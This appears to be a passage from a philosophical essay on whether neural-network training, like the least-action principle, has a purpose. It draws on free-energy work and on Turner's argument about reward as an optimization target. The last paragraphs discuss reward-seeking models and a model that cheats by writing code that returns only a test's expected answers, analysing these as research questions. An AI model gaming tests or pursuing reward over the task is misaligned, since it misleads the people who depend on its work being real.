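The final parameters are also a poor candidate for a target. In the ball example, the physicist chose the landing point before calculating the path, but nobody chooses a network's final parameters in advance. The initial parameters, the data and the update rule produce them, so a different random start will usually lead to different ones. If the run has a target, it has to be something more general, such as the set of parameters with low loss.

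Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target. We can redirect a robot by changing a few places in its memory, but a ball in a valley is harder to redirect. A training program is like the robot in this respect, because changing one minus sign in the code turns descent into ascent. This makes training very useful for the designers' purposes, but just as a steering wheel doesn't give a car a purpose, it doesn't give the training run a purpose of its own.

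In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John disagree about such cases. Steve distinguishes a hammer, whose function comes from people's intentions, from a living thing that benefits from what its parts do. Ramana thinks the hammer has the function of pounding nails in itself, because of how its matter is arranged. On Steve's view, training has a purpose only because of people's intentions, since the run doesn't benefit from a low loss. On Ramana's view, training could have a function of its own, as a hammer could, but having that kind of function is much less than trying to achieve something.

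### One run, several objectives

The code usually tells us which loss a training program uses, but a version of the problem with alternative Lagrangians remains.

Suppose a program moves the parameters a fixed distance at each step, in the direction that lowers the loss f fastest. If f is always positive, log f falls fastest in the same direction, so a program that uses f and one that uses log f produce the same run from every starting point. We can ask the designers which quantity they care about, and we can read in the code which one the program computes. But if the process itself aims at the function in its code, a programmer could change its aim by adding a logarithm that doesn't affect any step. It is simpler to say that the two programs calculate the same steps in different ways.

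The dialogue contains a proposal that might avoid this problem, and it is also the closest existing comparison between least action and training. John suggests that we can call something optimized for an objective if "the option that scores highest on this objective" is a much shorter description of it than any other description. He notes that least action already describes all of physics, so he treats it as background and asks how much a further objective shortens the description.

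John gives the example of a network trained to play Go. We could describe it by its size and the loss used to train it instead of listing every weight. We would also need to list some random details left over from the initial weights, but he expects this description to be far shorter. Steve objects that the laws of physics and a set of initial conditions also give a short description of a rock, which has no function.

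John is right to set least action aside, because it applies equally to a Go network and a rock. But the short description of the weights describes a procedure, in which we start with random numbers and apply the same update many times. Training seldom reaches the weights with the lowest possible loss. John allows for this by suggesting that we describe things as partly optimized. We then have to say where the optimization started and how far it went, and the obvious way is to describe the steps. So the proposal supports the claim that the loss plays a causal role much better than the claim that there is an aim.

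### Planning and merely following a path

Some people count least action as teleological. The 2025 forum post *alignment first intelligence later*, supporting the AI company Softmax, contrasts two ways of explaining how systems change. It lists Newton's F = ma under "etiology", where the past causes the future, and the principle of least action under "teleology", where the present is for the future. The author, whose research Softmax has funded, argues that AI labs should start from the alignment they want and build intelligence around it.

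Least action does not support that plan, whatever its merits. For the thrown ball, F = ma and the least-action principle are equivalent, so the post is contrasting two forms of the same law.

The post also quotes a more useful 2022 definition by researchers at DeepMind, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This seems to exclude the ball, which has no policy. Training is a less clear case. If we change how the parameters affect the loss, the next step changes, but the rule for calculating it does not. Similarly, a ball on a reshaped slope rolls differently under the same law. So training counts as an agent under this definition only if we treat the individual steps as its policy, and we would need a reason to do that for training and not for the ball.

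*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that living things are motivated to maximize entropy, roughly the range of states open to them, within limits that act somewhat like rewards. It adds that the same principle seems to describe the evolution of the physical universe. But a principle that covers both a hungry mouse and a cooling cup of tea can't by itself explain why only the mouse is looking for food.

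Researchers working on the free-energy principle have tried to supply this. According to the principle, we can describe many systems as if they had a model of their surroundings and acted to keep their surprise low. Variational free energy is an upper bound on that surprise. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, put the principle in a least-action form. They call any system with a suitable boundary between inside and outside a "particle". Among the particles that follow least-action paths, they attribute apparent autonomy or agency only to "strange" ones, which we can describe as inferring their own actions.

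*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) divides behaviour into three levels. A thermostat merely reacts, an insect may be sentient in a minimal technical sense, and a mammal may behave intentionally, which involves planning backwards from an intended goal state. In the ball example, the physicist, not the ball, worked backwards from the landing to calculate the action. When an animal plans, it represents the goal before it acts, so the goal can explain its behaviour without any influence from the future.

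Ernst Mayr made a related distinction in 1961. He held that an individual that has been "programmed", such as a bird starting its migration, can act purposefully, while a historical process such as evolution cannot. Training is hard to place in either category because it shapes a network through many small changes, much as evolution shapes a species, but does so by running a literal program.

It is clearer that plain gradient descent does not plan. It calculates the slope at the current parameters and takes a step, without comparing where different series of steps would lead. In this respect, it is like evolution or a rolling ball. A program that tried out several series of updates and kept the one with the lowest loss after a hundred steps would be planning in a minimal sense. So this conclusion applies to the usual methods and needn't hold for every possible way of training a network.

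The free-energy account of paths doesn't fit training especially well either. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* explains that its least-action description applies most naturally to systems that keep returning close to earlier states, as an animal returns to being fed and rested. A training run whose loss keeps falling does not return to its starting point. The paper adds that some open systems have no comparable established description.

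### The goals of the trained model

A process without aims can produce something that has them, as evolution did. Knowing what the designers intended and how the loss shaped a model is not enough to tell what the trained model will pursue. Alex Turner made this argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. He argues that training probably won't produce such agents. In his account, reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, which he describes as chiselling grooves into the agent's cognition. He denies that a reward function expresses how good different outcomes are, and says that a similar lesson applies to loss.

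One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without making it the goal of the animals it produced. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a certain place, which always contains the only red object. Training then equally favours agents that seek reward, the place or red objects.

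The lesson of alternative Lagrangians applies best here, since the same behaviour fits several goals and we can't tell from the code for the loss which one the model has. But these goals would lead to different behaviour in new situations. If we move the red object, we can see whether the agent follows it. No such test exists for alternative Lagrangians unless we change the system or bring in quantum theory.

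Other writers disagreed with Turner about how widely his argument applies. An early reply to the essay accepted that learned policies are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything", but added that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. It also questioned the particular exceptions Turner had in mind. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without a model of what its actions will lead to.

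Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate the algorithm from the model it trains. Some programs search for high-reward plans when choosing what to do. One method Turner discusses, value iteration, keeps a table of how much future reward each state can lead to and updates it until distant rewards affect present choices. We can reasonably say that such a system pursues reward, because it compares possible futures by their reward. This doesn't show that a network trained by policy gradients does the same.

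Turner has also withdrawn his argument that agents would develop other goals before they learned what reward was. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen any tendency they have to seek it. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will produce it spontaneously.

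Cheating on a task doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward. A model that writes code to return only the answers a test expects earns a high reward without solving the problem. It might be pursuing the reward, trying to pass the test, or repeating a habit that training strengthened. A better experiment would let the model choose between passing the test and raising the recorded reward while the test still fails.
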